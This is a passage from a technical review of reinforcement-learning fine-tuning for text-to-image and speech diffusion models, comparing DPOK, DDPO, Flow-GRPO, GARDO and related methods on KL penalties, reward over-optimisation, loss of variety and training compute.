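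Fan and colleagues tested the penalty on one prompt, the green rabbit, with 50 images per model. With the penalty, DPOK's model scored well on both ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor. Without it, some images had over-saturated colours and unnatural shapes. In supervised fine-tuning, the penalty also improved the aesthetic score but lowered the ImageReward score. Fan and colleagues attribute this difference to DPOK evaluating the penalty on new images after every update, while supervised fine-tuning evaluates it only on old ones. That explanation is plausible, but one prompt is weak evidence for it.

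Another run addressed a bias from the pretraining data. Given the prompt "Four roses", the pretrained model tended to draw whiskey, because Four Roses is a whiskey brand. After fine-tuning, it drew flowers, and the ImageReward score rose from −0.52 to 1.12.

To train on many prompts at once, Fan and colleagues generated 50,000 images, cut the penalty's weight to a tenth and added the value network described earlier. They evaluated the models on the training prompts, using 30 images per prompt.

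| Prompts | ImageReward before | ImageReward after | Aesthetic score before | Aesthetic score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 104 from MS-CoCo | 0.22 | 0.55 | 5.39 | 5.43 |
| 183 from Drawbench | 0.13 | 0.58 | 5.31 | 5.35 |

ImageReward rose much less than in the best single-prompt runs, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that many prompts require longer training and more tuning. The aesthetic score did not fall, but they did no run without the penalty on these prompts, so the penalty's contribution is unknown.

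### A penalty inside the reward

A program can also subtract the penalty from the reward and leave the rest of the policy gradient alone. Let L be the sum over a trajectory of the log-ratios log(p_θ / p_ref), whose average is the penalty. Differentiating that average gives

∇E[L] = E[ L · ∇ log p_θ(trajectory) ] + E[ ∇ log p_θ(trajectory) ]

The last term is zero, as it was for a constant baseline. Therefore, if we use r − β · L as the reward and treat it as a plain number, REINFORCE follows the exact gradient of the objective, including the part that DPOK drops.

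Putting the penalty inside the reward makes its gradient estimate noisier than putting it in the loss. In the original two-step example at θ = 0.1, the exact gradient of the penalty is 10.4. Every trajectory gives that value when the penalty is in the loss, whereas single-trajectory estimates with the penalty inside the reward average 10.4 with a standard deviation of about 16.

*DLPO* (Chen, Byun and colleagues, 2024) compared the two placements on WaveGrad 2, a speech diffusion model that turns text directly into a sound wave. The model was trained on 24 hours of recordings of one woman. The reward was UTMOS, a network that predicts how people would rate speech on a scale from 1 to 5, and a second such network, NISQA, served as a check. The paper's proposed method, also called DLPO, puts the ordinary denoising loss inside the reward instead of a KL divergence.

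| Method | UTMOS (training reward) | NISQA |
|---|---|---|
| WaveGrad 2 before fine-tuning | 2.90 | 3.74 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 2.18 | 3.00 |
| DDPO | 2.69 | 2.96 |
| KL penalty inside the reward | 3.02 | 3.73 |
| KL penalty in the loss (DPOK) | 3.18 | 3.76 |
| Denoising loss inside the reward (DLPO) | 3.65 | 4.02 |
| Recordings of real speech | 4.20 | 4.37 |

The two methods without a penalty made the speech noisy and lowered the score they were training on. Chen and colleagues attribute this to uncontrolled drift from the original model. Because the score fell, this was a breakdown of training rather than over-optimisation, and the penalties apparently helped by stabilising training.

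The penalty in the loss did slightly better than the one inside the reward, whose scores began to decline after about 100 to 120 batches. That is what its noisier gradient would lead one to expect. But a run that used only the denoising loss, with no speech score at all, reached a UTMOS of 3.16, so DPOK's gain on that measure may owe little to the reward. (Its NISQA score was lower, at 3.45.)

DLPO's lead is much larger. In a listening test with 11 people and 20 pairs of clips, an earlier version of DLPO won 67% of comparisons with the original model and lost 14%. Chen and colleagues suggest DLPO did best because its penalty matches the way the model was originally trained. The comparison with the KL penalties is less reliable because all three methods gave their penalties a weight of 1, although the penalties have different scales.

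DLPO's penalty also measures something different from the KL divergence, because its denoising loss contains no frozen copy of the pretrained model. According to the published algorithm, the program adds noise to speech that the current model has generated and checks how well the model predicts that noise. A model that drifted far from the pretrained one but still denoised its own output well would receive only a small penalty. Chen and colleagues state that DPOK's code measures the plain distance between the noise predictions of the fine-tuned and pretrained models. If so, the code does not compute the bound, and it penalises the steps more evenly than the formula does.

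### What the penalised model converges to

Many papers use the penalty to aim for the pretrained distribution reweighted by reward, p_ref(x_0) · exp(r(x_0)/β), divided by a constant. This distribution keeps the variety of the pretrained model and makes high-reward images more frequent. It is the exact optimum for a penalty on finished images, but generally not for DPOK's objective.

To see why, fix a starting noise x_T. Let P be the fine-tuned model's distribution over the rest of the trajectory and P_ref the pretrained model's. Let Z(x_T) be the average of exp(r(x_0)/β) over the images that the pretrained model makes from x_T, and define

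P* = P_ref · exp(r(x_0)/β) / Z(x_T)

Substituting this definition into the objective gives

E_P[r] − β · KL(P ‖ P_ref) = β · log Z(x_T) − β · KL(P ‖ P*)

The first term on the right does not depend on P, and the second is largest, at zero, when P = P*. For each starting noise, then, the best model does reweight its images by exp(r/β). But it has to divide by a different Z(x_T) for each one, because it cannot draw promising starting noises more often than the pretrained model does. Averaging over x_T gives

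p*(x_0) = p_ref(x_0) · exp(r(x_0)/β) · E_ref[ 1/Z(x_T) | x_0 ]

The last factor is the bias, which reduces the weight of images that come from good starting noises. In *Adjoint Matching*, Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024) call this the initial value function bias because log Z(x_T) is, up to scale, the best value obtainable from x_T.

The two-step example with β = 1 shows the size of the effect, if each step can take any distribution:

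| | Mean of x_0 | Variance of x_0 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0 | 0.51 | −1.51 |
| Optimum with per-step penalty | 0.34 | 0.28 | −0.71 |
| Pretrained distribution reweighted by exp(r/β) | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.50 |

The penalised model moves only about two-thirds as far as it should. In the extreme case of a deterministic sampler, x_T alone decides the image. Z(x_T) equals exp(r(x_0)/β), so the two factors cancel and the optimum is the pretrained model. Fine-tuning with the penalty would therefore have no effect, as Domingo-Enrich and colleagues point out.

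DPOK's actual update drops a gradient term, which gives it a different fixed point. If each step can take any distribution, the update settles where p_θ(x_(t−1) | x_t) is proportional to p_ref(x_(t−1) | x_t) · exp(V(x_(t−1))/β). Here V is the expected reward without the KL penalties from later steps. Early steps therefore put too much probability on states from which a high reward requires later steps to diverge far from the pretrained model.

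These optima may be a poor guide to a real run. In the single-prompt experiments, Fan and colleagues used a weight of 10 on the reward and 0.01 on the penalty, which makes β = 0.001. With that β, the reweighted target would make an image about 22,000 times more probable for every extra 0.01 of ImageReward, leaving almost none of the pretrained distribution's variety. The penalty in DPOK is better understood as a way to slow drift from the pretrained model during a short training run than as a way to reach a chosen distribution. The next section discusses whether slowing the drift prevents over-optimisation.

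### Removing the influence of the starting noise

One remedy is to train the distribution of the starting noise as well. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024) add its divergence from the original Gaussian to the penalty in *Fine-Tuning of Continuous-Time Diffusion Models as Entropy-Regularized Control*, though their printed objective mistakenly halves this term. They prove that the best starting distribution is proportional to p(x_T) · Z(x_T), and that the finished images then follow the reweighted distribution exactly. In the two-step example with β = 1, the sampler would draw x_2 from N(0.50, 0.75) instead of N(0, 1).

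They also prove that, at this optimum, the paths leading to any given image have the same distribution as in the pretrained model. The second part of the split in the proof of the bound is therefore zero, so the sum over trajectories equals the divergence between finished images. The bound is loose for an arbitrary model, but it is exact at the optimum if the model can also choose its starting noise.

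The tutorial *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024) derives the reweighted distribution from an objective that looks like DPOK's. However, the tutorial starts its sum of divergences one step earlier, at T + 1, and so includes the choice of x_T. The result does not follow from DPOK's sum, which lacks that term.

Uehara and colleagues first train a network to predict the final reward from the starting noise. They then train a second diffusion process to generate good starting noise, and finally fine-tune the original model starting from that noise. They compared this method, ELEGANT, with PPO using a KL penalty in the reward. On a protein task, ELEGANT reached a reward of 0.98 with a divergence of 32, while PPO reached 0.96 with a divergence of 95. On a task with short DNA sequences, both reached 0.98, with a divergence of 82 for ELEGANT and 110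 for PPO. But ELEGANT also backpropagates through the reward and the sampler, which may explain much of its advantage. The published ablation removes the penalty and the learned starting noise together, so it does not isolate the effect of the learned noise.

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues avoid the second model by using what they call a memoryless sampler, whose noise is chosen so that x_0 does not depend on x_T. Z(x_T) is then the same for every starting noise, which removes the bias. In the two-step example, the pretrained model could draw x_1 from N(0, 0.5) regardless of x_2. x_1 and x_0 would keep the same distributions, but neither would depend on x_2.

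An exact reversal of the noising process is practically memoryless, because x_T retains almost no information about the image. The standard sampler of Ho and colleagues approximates this reversal, and Domingo-Enrich and colleagues list it as memoryless. They cite DPOK as a method whose penalty is poorly understood, but DPOK's formulas use this sampler, so its bias from the starting noise should be small when the steps are small. The bias is a more serious problem for samplers that add little or no noise.

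For a straight-line flow, the memoryless schedule is g_t = √2 · √(t/(1 − t)), which is Flow-GRPO's formula with a = 1.41 instead of 0.7. By the general condition that Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove, any positive a would make the sampler memoryless if the steps were infinitely small, because the noise grows without limit near t = 1. But if the data are single numbers from N(0, 1) and the first step uses the noise strength of t = 0.9, the correlation between starting noise and result is still about 0.3 with ten steps. With DanceGRPO's constant noise of 0.3, the correlation is about 0.93 even with tiny steps, although DanceGRPO has no KL penalty by default.

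Domingo-Enrich and colleagues nevertheless describe the schedule with √2 as necessary, because only this schedule preserves the relation between velocity and score during fine-tuning. This lets a developer train with noise and then deploy an ODE sampler without changing the distribution. Flow-GRPO, with a = 0.7, lacks this guarantee. Raising a to 1.41 might not be practical, because Flow-GRPO's training fails when the noise is too strong.

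*Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) treats the memoryless schedule as a sufficient condition and extends the training method of Domingo-Enrich and colleagues to other noise schedules. This gives developers more choice of sampler, but a schedule that leaves the final sample partly dependent on the starting noise x_T brings back the bias unless that noise is trained too.

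## Over-optimisation and loss of variety

When a model is trained heavily to maximise a reward, it can exploit a mistake in the reward function, raising the score without improving the property it is meant to measure. Its images can also get worse in ways the reward function doesn't measure, or become nearly identical to one another. Papers often call all three problems reward hacking, but they have different causes, so a remedy for one may do little for another.

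### How the failures look

Black and colleagues found a clear case of exploitation when they used DDPO to train a model on prompts of the form "n animals", with a reward based on LLaVA's description of the image. The model learned to write text in the image instead of drawing the right number of animals. One image showed eight turtles below the words "sixx ttutttas". LLaVA tends to rely on text in an image, so the picture earned a high reward despite showing the wrong number of turtles.

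The incompressibility run failed differently. As training went on, the images lost all recognisable content and turned into high-frequency noise. Noise does produce large JPEG files, so the reward function was measuring file size correctly. A more accurate measure would not have helped, because the reward depended on nothing except file size.

*PRDP* (2024) compared its KL-regularised method with DDPO over 250 epochs of training, using the aesthetic predictor and the same 45 animals as Black and colleagues. DDPO eventually generated similar images for all the prompts. The predictor could not penalise this because it does not take the prompt as input. The KL-regularised method kept the images matched to their prompts, although the two algorithms differ in more than the KL penalty.

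Even a perfect reward function would not prevent a loss of variety, because expected reward is highest when the model always produces the best image. If two images are equally common under the pretrained model and score 8.0 and 8.1, the policy that maximises expected reward never produces the first. A KL penalty keeps both, because its usual target is the pretrained distribution reweighted by exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the penalty's weight. With β = 0.1, the better image becomes 2.7 times as common as the other, and with β = 0.02, about 150 times. The penalty therefore preserves variety only if β is large enough compared with the differences in reward.

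### DDPO against DPOK

Fan and colleagues found in their test on the green rabbit that DPOK's penalty preserved image quality. Black and colleagues replied with a comparison in which DDPO, without any penalty, scored higher than DPOK on all four of DPOK's main prompts. They started from the same base model, also trained low-rank adapters, and used the same reward and number of test images. But they copied DPOK's scores from its paper instead of running it themselves, and much else differed:

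| | DPOK | DDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained | One per prompt | One for all four prompts |
| Images per round | 10 | 256 |
| Updates over 20,000 images | 10,000 | About 310 |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.0003 |
| Baseline subtracted from the reward | None in the basic method | Running mean for each prompt |
| KL penalty | Yes | No |

Some of these differences make DDPO's result more impressive. If its 20,000 reward queries cover all four prompts together, it used only about 5,000 images per prompt, a quarter as many as DPOK. But any of the other differences could explain the higher scores. The baseline alone may explain them, given how much Fan and colleagues gained on one of these prompts by adding a value network. The comparison suggests that DDPO's settings optimise the reward better, but finding out whether a penalty would help or hurt DDPO would require running it with and without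 one.

The comparison also ends too early to test whether the penalty delays over-optimisation. DPOK's paper gives scores at only one point, after 20,000 images. In the DDPO run, the aesthetic score for "four wolves in the park" began to fall within 25,000 queries, while the model was still training on ImageReward. Black and colleagues call this significant over-optimisation, though neither severe nor unreasonably fast. A penalty that delayed such a decline would show most of its benefit later, when there are no DPOK scores.

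### Early stopping

Black and colleagues also left out the penalty because work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton from 2022 suggested that a KL penalty may in practice be equivalent to stopping early. A model usually moves further from its pretrained version as training continues. If the penalty only slows the model along the same path, an earlier checkpoint from an unpenalised run offers the same combination of reward and quality for less computation. Black and colleagues applied early stopping by hand when they chose which checkpoints to display.

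Testing the claim requires comparing models that have reached the same reward. *Reward-Directed Score-Based Diffusion Models via q-Learning* (2024) reports that DDPO earned the highest average reward but moved far from the data distribution, whereas DPOK stayed closer to it but earned less reward. Stopping DDPO early would produce the same trade-off, and an earlier checkpoint with the same reward as DPOK might have been just as close to the data.

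Liu and colleagues came nearer to a proper test with Flow-GRPO, because their runs with and without the penalty reached almost the same task scores. They set β to 0.04 for GenEval and text rendering and to 0.01 for PickScore, choosing values that kept the divergence small and nearly constant during training. They then measured image quality on DrawBench, a separate and more varied set of prompts:

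| Training reward | KL penalty | Task score | Aesthetic score | DeQA | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | | | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 | 3.33 |
| GenEval | No | 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 2.94 |
| GenEval | Yes | 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 3.51 |
| Text rendering | No | 0.93 | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 3.15 |
| Text rendering | Yes | 0.92 | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 3.42 |
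| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 | 3.57 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 | 3.66 |

On the GenEval task, DeQA, which measures visible defects such as distortion and damaged texture, fell by 1.30 points without the penalty and by only 0.06 with it, at the same GenEval score. The text-rendering results follow the same pattern. In both tasks the reward function checks for particular content and does not measure how the rest of the picture looks, so the drop in quality scores is mainly a loss of quality and not necessarily exploitation.

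With PickScore as the reward, quality held up even without the penalty. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because PickScore overlaps with their quality metrics. However, the outputs converged to a single style, and different random seeds gave almost identical pictures. The penalty prevented this loss of variety. Liu and colleagues show both results only in sample images and report no diversity score, so the size of the effect is unknown.

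Liu and colleagues conclude from their learning curves that the penalty is not equivalent to early stopping, because the penalised run matches the unpenalised run's reward and preserves image quality, though it takes longer to train. This is the best evidence against the equivalence in image generation, but the table alone is not conclusive. GenEval scores level off near 1, and an unpenalised run can go on changing its images after its score has stopped rising. The strictest comparison would use the first checkpoint of that run to reach 0.95, when its images may still have been good. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that some prompts still led to reward hacking with the penalty in place.

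*iADD* (2026) uses a stricter protocol, measuring diversity at a fixed reward of 0.38 and reward at a fixed diversity of 1.285, so that a method cannot appear more varied merely because it has learned less. By these measures, a DPOK-style KL penalty made training more robust against reward hacking but did not match the paper's own method, which has no KL term. Since this comparison comes from a paper proposing a competing method, it is better evidence about whether the penalty is the best available tool than about whether it works.

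### Protecting the early steps

Barceló and colleagues measured loss of variety directly. They fine-tuned a diffusion model of celebrity faces, which takes no prompts, on DDPO's two file-size rewards and the aesthetic score. To find out which steps produced the changes, they started sampling with the fine-tuned model and switched to the pretrained one partway through. Even switching halfway barely changed the final image, so the fine-tuned model had made most of its difference during the early, noisy steps, which also determine the broad features of a face.

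Hierarchical Reward Fine-tuning (HRF) starts from partly noised images and applies DDPO only to the remaining steps. With 40 sampling steps, a typical run started from around step 10, 20 or 30. The starting image already fixes some of the layout, which limits how far different faces can converge. A variant, HRF-D, chooses the starting step automatically, seeking the largest gain in reward after subtracting a penalty for distance from the original image.

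Barceló and colleagues measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many clearly different images a set contains. The scores below are based on comparisons of the images' CLIP vectors.

| Task | Measure | Pretrained | DDPO | HRF | HRF-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic quality | Reward | 5.11 | 5.55 | 5.18 | 5.41 |
| | Vendi score | 10.34 | 4.55 | 9.89 | 9.59 |
| Larger files | File size | 17.26 | 21.59 | 23.81 | 38.77 |
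| | Vendi score | 10.34 | 8.63 | 9.84 | 10.30 |
| Smaller files | File size | 17.26 | 5.30 | 8.40 | 5.20 |
| | Vendi score | 10.34 | 13.04 | 11.92 | 12.80 |

DDPO lost more than half its variety on the aesthetic task. HRF kept nearly all of its variety, but its reward rose by only 0.07 points, compared with 0.44 for DDPO, so it may have stayed varied mostly because it learned so little. Barceló and colleagues describe the rewards as similar, which doesn't fit these figures. HRF-D's result is more convincing, with about two-thirds of DDPO's gain in reward and 13% of its loss of variety. However, HRF-D used a learning rate 30 times as high as DDPO's on this task, so the choice of steps was not the only difference.

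On the larger-files task, both HRF variants earned more reward than DDPO and kept more variety. On the smaller-files task, variety did not collapse under DDPO. Its Vendi score rose above the pretrained model's, which Barceló and colleagues count as a departure from the original distribution, not an improvement.

*DiverseGRPO* (2025) also protects the early steps, by applying a stronger penalty to them. This counteracts an imbalance in the standard per-step KL penalty, which is weakest at these noisy steps, where variety is decided. But some rewards depend on the early steps. A model that lays out three dogs has to change those steps to draw four, so protecting them is likely to hurt performance most on counting and position tasks.

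The same method rewards variety directly. It clusters the generated images by visual similarity and gives a bonus to images in under-represented clusters. If 20 of 24 images share one style, the other four get the bonus. A failed image can also be unusual, so the bonus has to stay in proportion to the quality score from the reward model, and a separate weight controls its influence. The bonus addresses only loss of variety and cannot correct a reward model that overrates every cluster.

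### Staying close to real images

The usual penalty averages over images from the fine-tuned model, which makes dropping a whole category of images fairly cheap. Suppose the pretrained model draws photographs and paintings equally often, and training raises the share of paintings to q. The usual penalty is KL(p_θ ‖ p_ref), and the reverse order, KL(p_ref ‖ p_θ), averages over the original images instead:

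| Share of paintings, q | KL(p_θ ‖ p_ref) | KL(p_ref ‖ p_θ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 0.999 | 0.69 | 2.76 |
| 1 | 0.69 | Infinite |

If the original model produces paintings and photographs equally often, the usual penalty, KL(fine-tuned ‖ original), rises to at most 0.69 as photographs disappear. A large enough reward for paintings can therefore outweigh the penalty for losing photographs completely. If the two distributions are swapped, giving KL(original ‖ fine-tuned), the penalty grows without limit as photographs disappear.

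Data-regularised diffusion reinforcement learning (DDRL) uses this second order, but with real images instead of images from the pretrained model. According to the survey by Liu, He and Li, it adds α · KL(p_data ‖ p_θ) to the training loss, where p_data is the distribution of an existing dataset. This divergence equals a constant minus the average log-likelihood of the data under the model. Ordinary denoising training optimises a bound on that likelihood, so a developer can approximate the penalty by continuing to train on real images and doesn't need a frozen copy of the model.

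The formula protects strongly against forgetting kinds of images that occur in the data, but less against exploitation of the reward function. If 10% of a model's images exploit the reward function and the rest match the data, the penalty is only 0.11. The usual KL penalty can be far larger for images that the pretrained model would almost never make. Quality should benefit if the dataset is good, since most of the model's output has to resemble it.

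Liu, He and Li report that tests of DDRL used more than a million GPU hours and 10,000 human evaluations. They conclude that data regularisation is critical for preventing reward hacking in large-scale training. The tests were unusually large, but these figures don't show how much better DDRL performed than a standard penalty.

### Penalising only suspicious images

A standard penalty applies to every image, whether or not its reward is deserved. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) argues that this slows learning unnecessarily, because only images with misleading rewards need correcting. The paper calls a reward hackable if some model that maximises it does worse on the true objective than the pretrained model. Larger reward models make fewer mistakes, but the paper notes that they remain unreliable on unfamiliar images.

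GARDO, a method from He and colleagues, checks for misleading rewards by comparing the training reward with scores from two other models, an aesthetic predictor and ImageReward. For each image, it computes the share of the batch that the image beats on the training reward, then subtracts the average share that it beats on the other two scores. Suppose the training reward measures text rendering. An image that beats 95% of the batch on that reward but only 20% and 30% on the other scores has a difference of 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70, which suggests that its reward is misleading. An image with shares of 95%, 90% and 80% has a difference of only 0.10. GARDO applies the KL penalty only to the images with the largest differences, and He and colleagues found that penalising about 10% of each batch was enough to prevent reward hacking.

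Of the remedies, this one targets exploitation most directly. It should also catch images whose quality has collapsed, as long as the other two models give them low scores. It will miss any flaw that all three models share. If the training reward, the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward all overrate glossy artwork, the difference stays small and the penalty never applies.

GARDO also periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the model in training. He et al. observed that learning slowed as the model moved away from a fixed reference, because the penalty came to dominate the update. Replacing the reference solves this problem, but the penalty no longer counts drift that occurred before the latest replacement. It therefore limits how fast the model drifts but not the total drift, so protection against over-optimisation depends more on the check for suspicious images.

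Neither change preserves variety, because a model can still converge on a single image whose high score is justified. GARDO therefore has a third part, which increases the advantage of images that are both good and unlike the others in their group. This adjustment never turns a negative advantage into a positive one, so training does not favour bad images for being unusual.

He and colleagues illustrate their full method with a small network trained on a mixture of Gaussian clusters, several of which carry a high reward. DDPO with a strong KL penalty hardly increased the reward, and DDPO with a weak penalty collapsed onto few clusters. The diversity adjustment alone found several high-reward clusters, including one that the pretrained model almost never produced. The full method found all the high-reward clusters and reached the highest reward. For text-to-image models, they report less reward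 hacking and more variety without slower learning, on several training rewards and on metrics not used in training.

The claim that a fixed reference prevents a model from discovering new behaviour seems too strong. Flow-GRPO trained a model with a fixed reference and a penalty on every image, and the model learned to place objects almost perfectly, which the pretrained model had rarely managed. The penalty slowed learning in that case but did not prevent it.

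### Distance and direction

A KL penalty grows as a model moves away from its pretrained version, even when the change improves its outputs. *Preserving Pretrained CFG Structure in RL for Diffusion Models* (2026) illustrates this with classifier-free guidance, which changes a model's outputs without training. On the image model Z-Image, sampling with a guidance weight of 5 instead of no guidance raised the GenEval score from 0.258 to 0.667 and the DeQA score from 3.02 to 3.92. If fine-tuning taught the unguided model to produce the same images, the KL penalty would discourage that improvement as much as an equally large change towards noise.

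The paper's proposal, conditional contrast regularization, therefore constrains the direction of the update. It tries to preserve the part of each update that agrees with the difference the prompt makes to the pretrained model's predictions, which is the same difference that guidance uses. This mainly addresses declining image quality and prompt alignment. Guidance itself makes samples less varied, so a method that favours its direction may need separate protection against collapse.

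## The cost of samples, compared with language-model RLHF

Calling one training method more sample-efficient than another can mean that it needs fewer reward queries, fewer runs of the network or less hardware time. These measures often rank methods differently. For example, TempFlow-GRPO reached a GenEval score of 0.95 with about a third of Flow-GRPO's updates, but it had to score roughly ten times as many images per prompt.

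Which measure matters most depends on the reward function. Computing the size of a JPEG file takes almost no time, so nearly all the time goes to running the diffusion model. When a person has to judge every image, the model's running time hardly matters. Black and colleagues plot their results against the number of reward queries because scoring becomes the bottleneck in many practical applications. For their prompt-matching task, they ran LLaVA on a separate machine with eight A100 GPUs.

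### The arithmetic of a DDPO run

Black and colleagues report the time that DDPO took to process 50,000 images, with 256 images per iteration and 50 denoising steps per image. The other totals follow from these settings:

| Quantity | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Reward queries | | 50,000 |
| Iterations | 50,000 / 256 | about 195 |
| Updates of the network (DDPO_IS) | 195 × 4 | about 780 |
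| Denoising steps | 50,000 × 50 | 2.5 million |
| Network evaluations while sampling | 2.5 million × 2 | 5 million |
| Network evaluations while training | 2.5 million × 2 | 5 million |
| Time on a v4-64 TPU pod | | about 4 hours |

The factor of 2 comes from guidance, which needs two noise estimates at every step, in training as well as in sampling.

During training, a backward pass follows each evaluation and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so an evaluation in training takes about three times as much computation as one in sampling. Sampling takes the equivalent of 5 million forward evaluations and training takes 15 million, so about three-quarters of the computation goes into the update. Faster sampling alone could save at most a quarter of the total, and larger savings require training on fewer steps.

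The number in "v4-64" counts processor cores, and each chip has two, so the run took about 128 chip-hours, or 9 chip-seconds per image. Reward-weighted regression also took about four hours to reach 50,000 images, on a v3-128 pod with a similar theoretical peak speed. Based on the number of evaluations, it should have needed only about a third of DDPO's computation, since it trains on far fewer noise levels per image. Evaluation counts therefore predict hardware time poorly, because hardware time also depends on how fully a program uses the chips.

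In DPOK's single-prompt runs, Fan and colleagues made 10,000 updates, each with a batch of 32, using 20,000 images. Each round had only ten new images, so a batch was probably 32 single denoising steps from their trajectories. That would give 320,000 step gradients, or 16 per image, compared with DDPO's 50. Because DPOK made many small updates and DDPO made a few large ones, the number of gradient steps is a poor guide to which run used more compute.

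### Episode counts

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for language models, an episode is one complete answer, which corresponds to one finished image from a diffusion model. OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper reports 256,000 episodes on about 31,000 prompts.

| Run | Scored outputs | Prompts | Outputs per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPO, file size | 50,000 | 398 | 126 |
| DDPO, aesthetic score | 50,000 | 45 | 1,111 |
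| DPOK, one prompt | 20,000 | 1 | 20,000 |
| DPOK, Drawbench prompts | 50,000 | 183 | 273 |
| InstructGPT | 256,000 | about 31,000 | about 8 |

The diffusion runs of 2023 used fewer scored outputs in total than language-model RLHF, but many more per prompt. Newer runs are larger in both fields. DeepSeek used GRPO to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model it described in 2025, for 10,400 updates on 512 answers each. That is about 5.3 million answers, with 16 to each question. The rewards came from rules that check answers, not from human feedback. In diffusion, DanceGRPO used more than 10,000 prompts, so the method is not limited to the short prompt lists of 2023.

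These counts support the conclusion that policy gradients can visibly change a large diffusion model with tens of thousands of scored images, no more than language-model developers were already using. They do not show that either kind of model learns more from each sample, because the tasks were too different. InstructGPT was trained to follow instructions of almost any kind, whereas DDPO was used to reduce the file size of animal pictures or make them prettier. The runs also differed in the quality of the pretrained model, the reward function and the point at which training stopped. No controlled comparison seems to exist, and it is hard to see how to design one, because an improvement in a picture has no natural equivalent in a text answer.

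### Is an image more expensive than an answer?

In their survey, Liu, He and Li state that sampling takes far more compute for diffusion and flow models than for language models, because one image takes dozens to hundreds of steps. The difference arises because each denoising step processes the whole image. The number of steps alone does not explain it, since a language model runs once per token and an answer can have thousands of tokens.

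Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium divides a 512 by 512 image into 1,024 patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. Ten denoising steps therefore take about as much arithmetic as 10,000 tokens in a language model of the same size, and guidance doubles that. Generating an image takes far more arithmetic than generating a short reply, but about as much as generating a long chain of reasoning. DeepSeek let R1-Zero's answers run to 32,768 tokens, and later to 65,536.

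Images have an advantage in hardware time, because a chip can process 1,024 patches at once, whereas a language model has to finish each token before it starts the next. Language models are also often much larger. OpenAI put the reinforcement learning of its 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT model at 60 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10^15 operations per second). DDPO's four hours come to at most 1.5 petaflop/s-days, which assumes that every chip ran at peak speed throughout. InstructGPT used at least eight times as much computation per scored output. The survey's claim is therefore true for short answers and models of equal size, but not in general.

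### Tokens and denoising steps

The two settings share the same basic problem, since both usually spread one terminal reward over many actions. They differ in several details:

| | Language models | Denoising |
|---|---|---|
| Action | One token from a fixed vocabulary | A whole array, with 16,384 numbers in Stable Diffusion v1.4 |
| Number of actions | Varies, because the model decides when to stop | Fixed by the sampler |
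| Amount of randomness | Changes with training | Usually fixed by the sampler |
| Network passes to train on one output | One over the whole answer | One for each trained step |
| Clip range | 0.2 in InstructGPT | 0.0001 in DDPO and DPOK |
| Baseline | Value network in InstructGPT, group mean in R1-Zero | Running mean in DDPO, value network in DPOK's multi-prompt runs, group mean in Flow-GRPO |

These methods have managed to learn by random exploration even though each action has 16,384 dimensions, probably because the pretrained model turns almost any draw of noise into a plausible picture. Exploration is also more dependable than in a language model in one respect, because a denoising policy with a fixed σ_t keeps adding the same amount of noise. A language model can put so much probability on one next token at each step that all its answers to a question are the same, which leaves GRPO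 with nothing to compare. The finished images from a denoising policy can still converge, though, as the previous section showed.

A language model can learn to exploit a reward model that favours longer answers by writing more, but a denoising policy cannot add steps because their number is fixed.

The difference in network passes has the largest effect on compute. A language model predicts each token from the ones before it, so one pass over a finished answer gives the probabilities of all its tokens. However, the program has to keep intermediate results for the whole answer in memory until the backward pass. The states of a denoising trajectory are separate arrays that share no computation, so the program has to run the network again for each one. It can process the steps one at a time, so memory use does not grow with the number of steps. Skipping a denoising step in the update therefore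 saves a full forward and backward pass.

The clip ranges differ by a factor of 2,000, probably because of the averaged log-ratios described earlier, so the difference is weak evidence of how far the two kinds of model move in an update.

### Shorter trajectories and moving windows

If sampling uses S denoising steps and the update trains on U of them, an image costs roughly

S + 3U

forward evaluations, or twice that with guidance. For DDPO, S = U = 50, which gives 200. Flow-GRPO's reduction from 40 steps to 10 lowers the cost from 160 to 40, in line with the fourfold speedup that its developers measured. Branching methods save sampling steps by letting several images share the early part of a trajectory.

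MixGRPO (2025) mainly reduces U. It uses the SDE sampler only inside a short window of consecutive steps and the ODE sampler everywhere else. Only the steps inside the window have a density, so only they enter the policy gradient. The window starts at the noisiest steps and moves towards the cleaner ones during training, so that training covers the whole trajectory.

With 25 sampling steps and a window of four, the formula gives 25 + 12 = 37 for MixGRPO. DanceGRPO trains on 60% of its 25 steps, which gives 25 + 45 = 70, so MixGRPO should take 47% less computation. The MixGRPO paper reports that training time fell by nearly 50%. Steps outside the window need no density, so a faster variant, MixGRPO-Flash, covers them with a higher-order ODE solver, which can take fewer, larger steps. The paper reports that this variant reduces training time by 71%.

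Other researchers' timings vary more. In the comparisons described earlier, MixGRPO took 16% less time per iteration than DanceGRPO in Ding and Ye's experiments and 59% less in Li and colleagues' experiments. HPS did not fall meaningfully in either. The amount of time saved depends on the settings and on how long a program spends on scoring and other work that the window does not affect.

A window might also improve learning per update, because when a group of images starts from the same noise, all the differences between them then come from a few steps. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *FLOWSE-GRPO*, found some evidence for this in speech enhancement, where a flow-matching model turns a noisy recording into a clean one. They trained with seven to ten denoising steps and added noise at only two consecutive ones, starting at the first, second or third. The reward rose faster per update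 than when they trained on all the steps. Their comparison changed both where the sampler adds noise and which steps the update uses, so it does not show which change helped.

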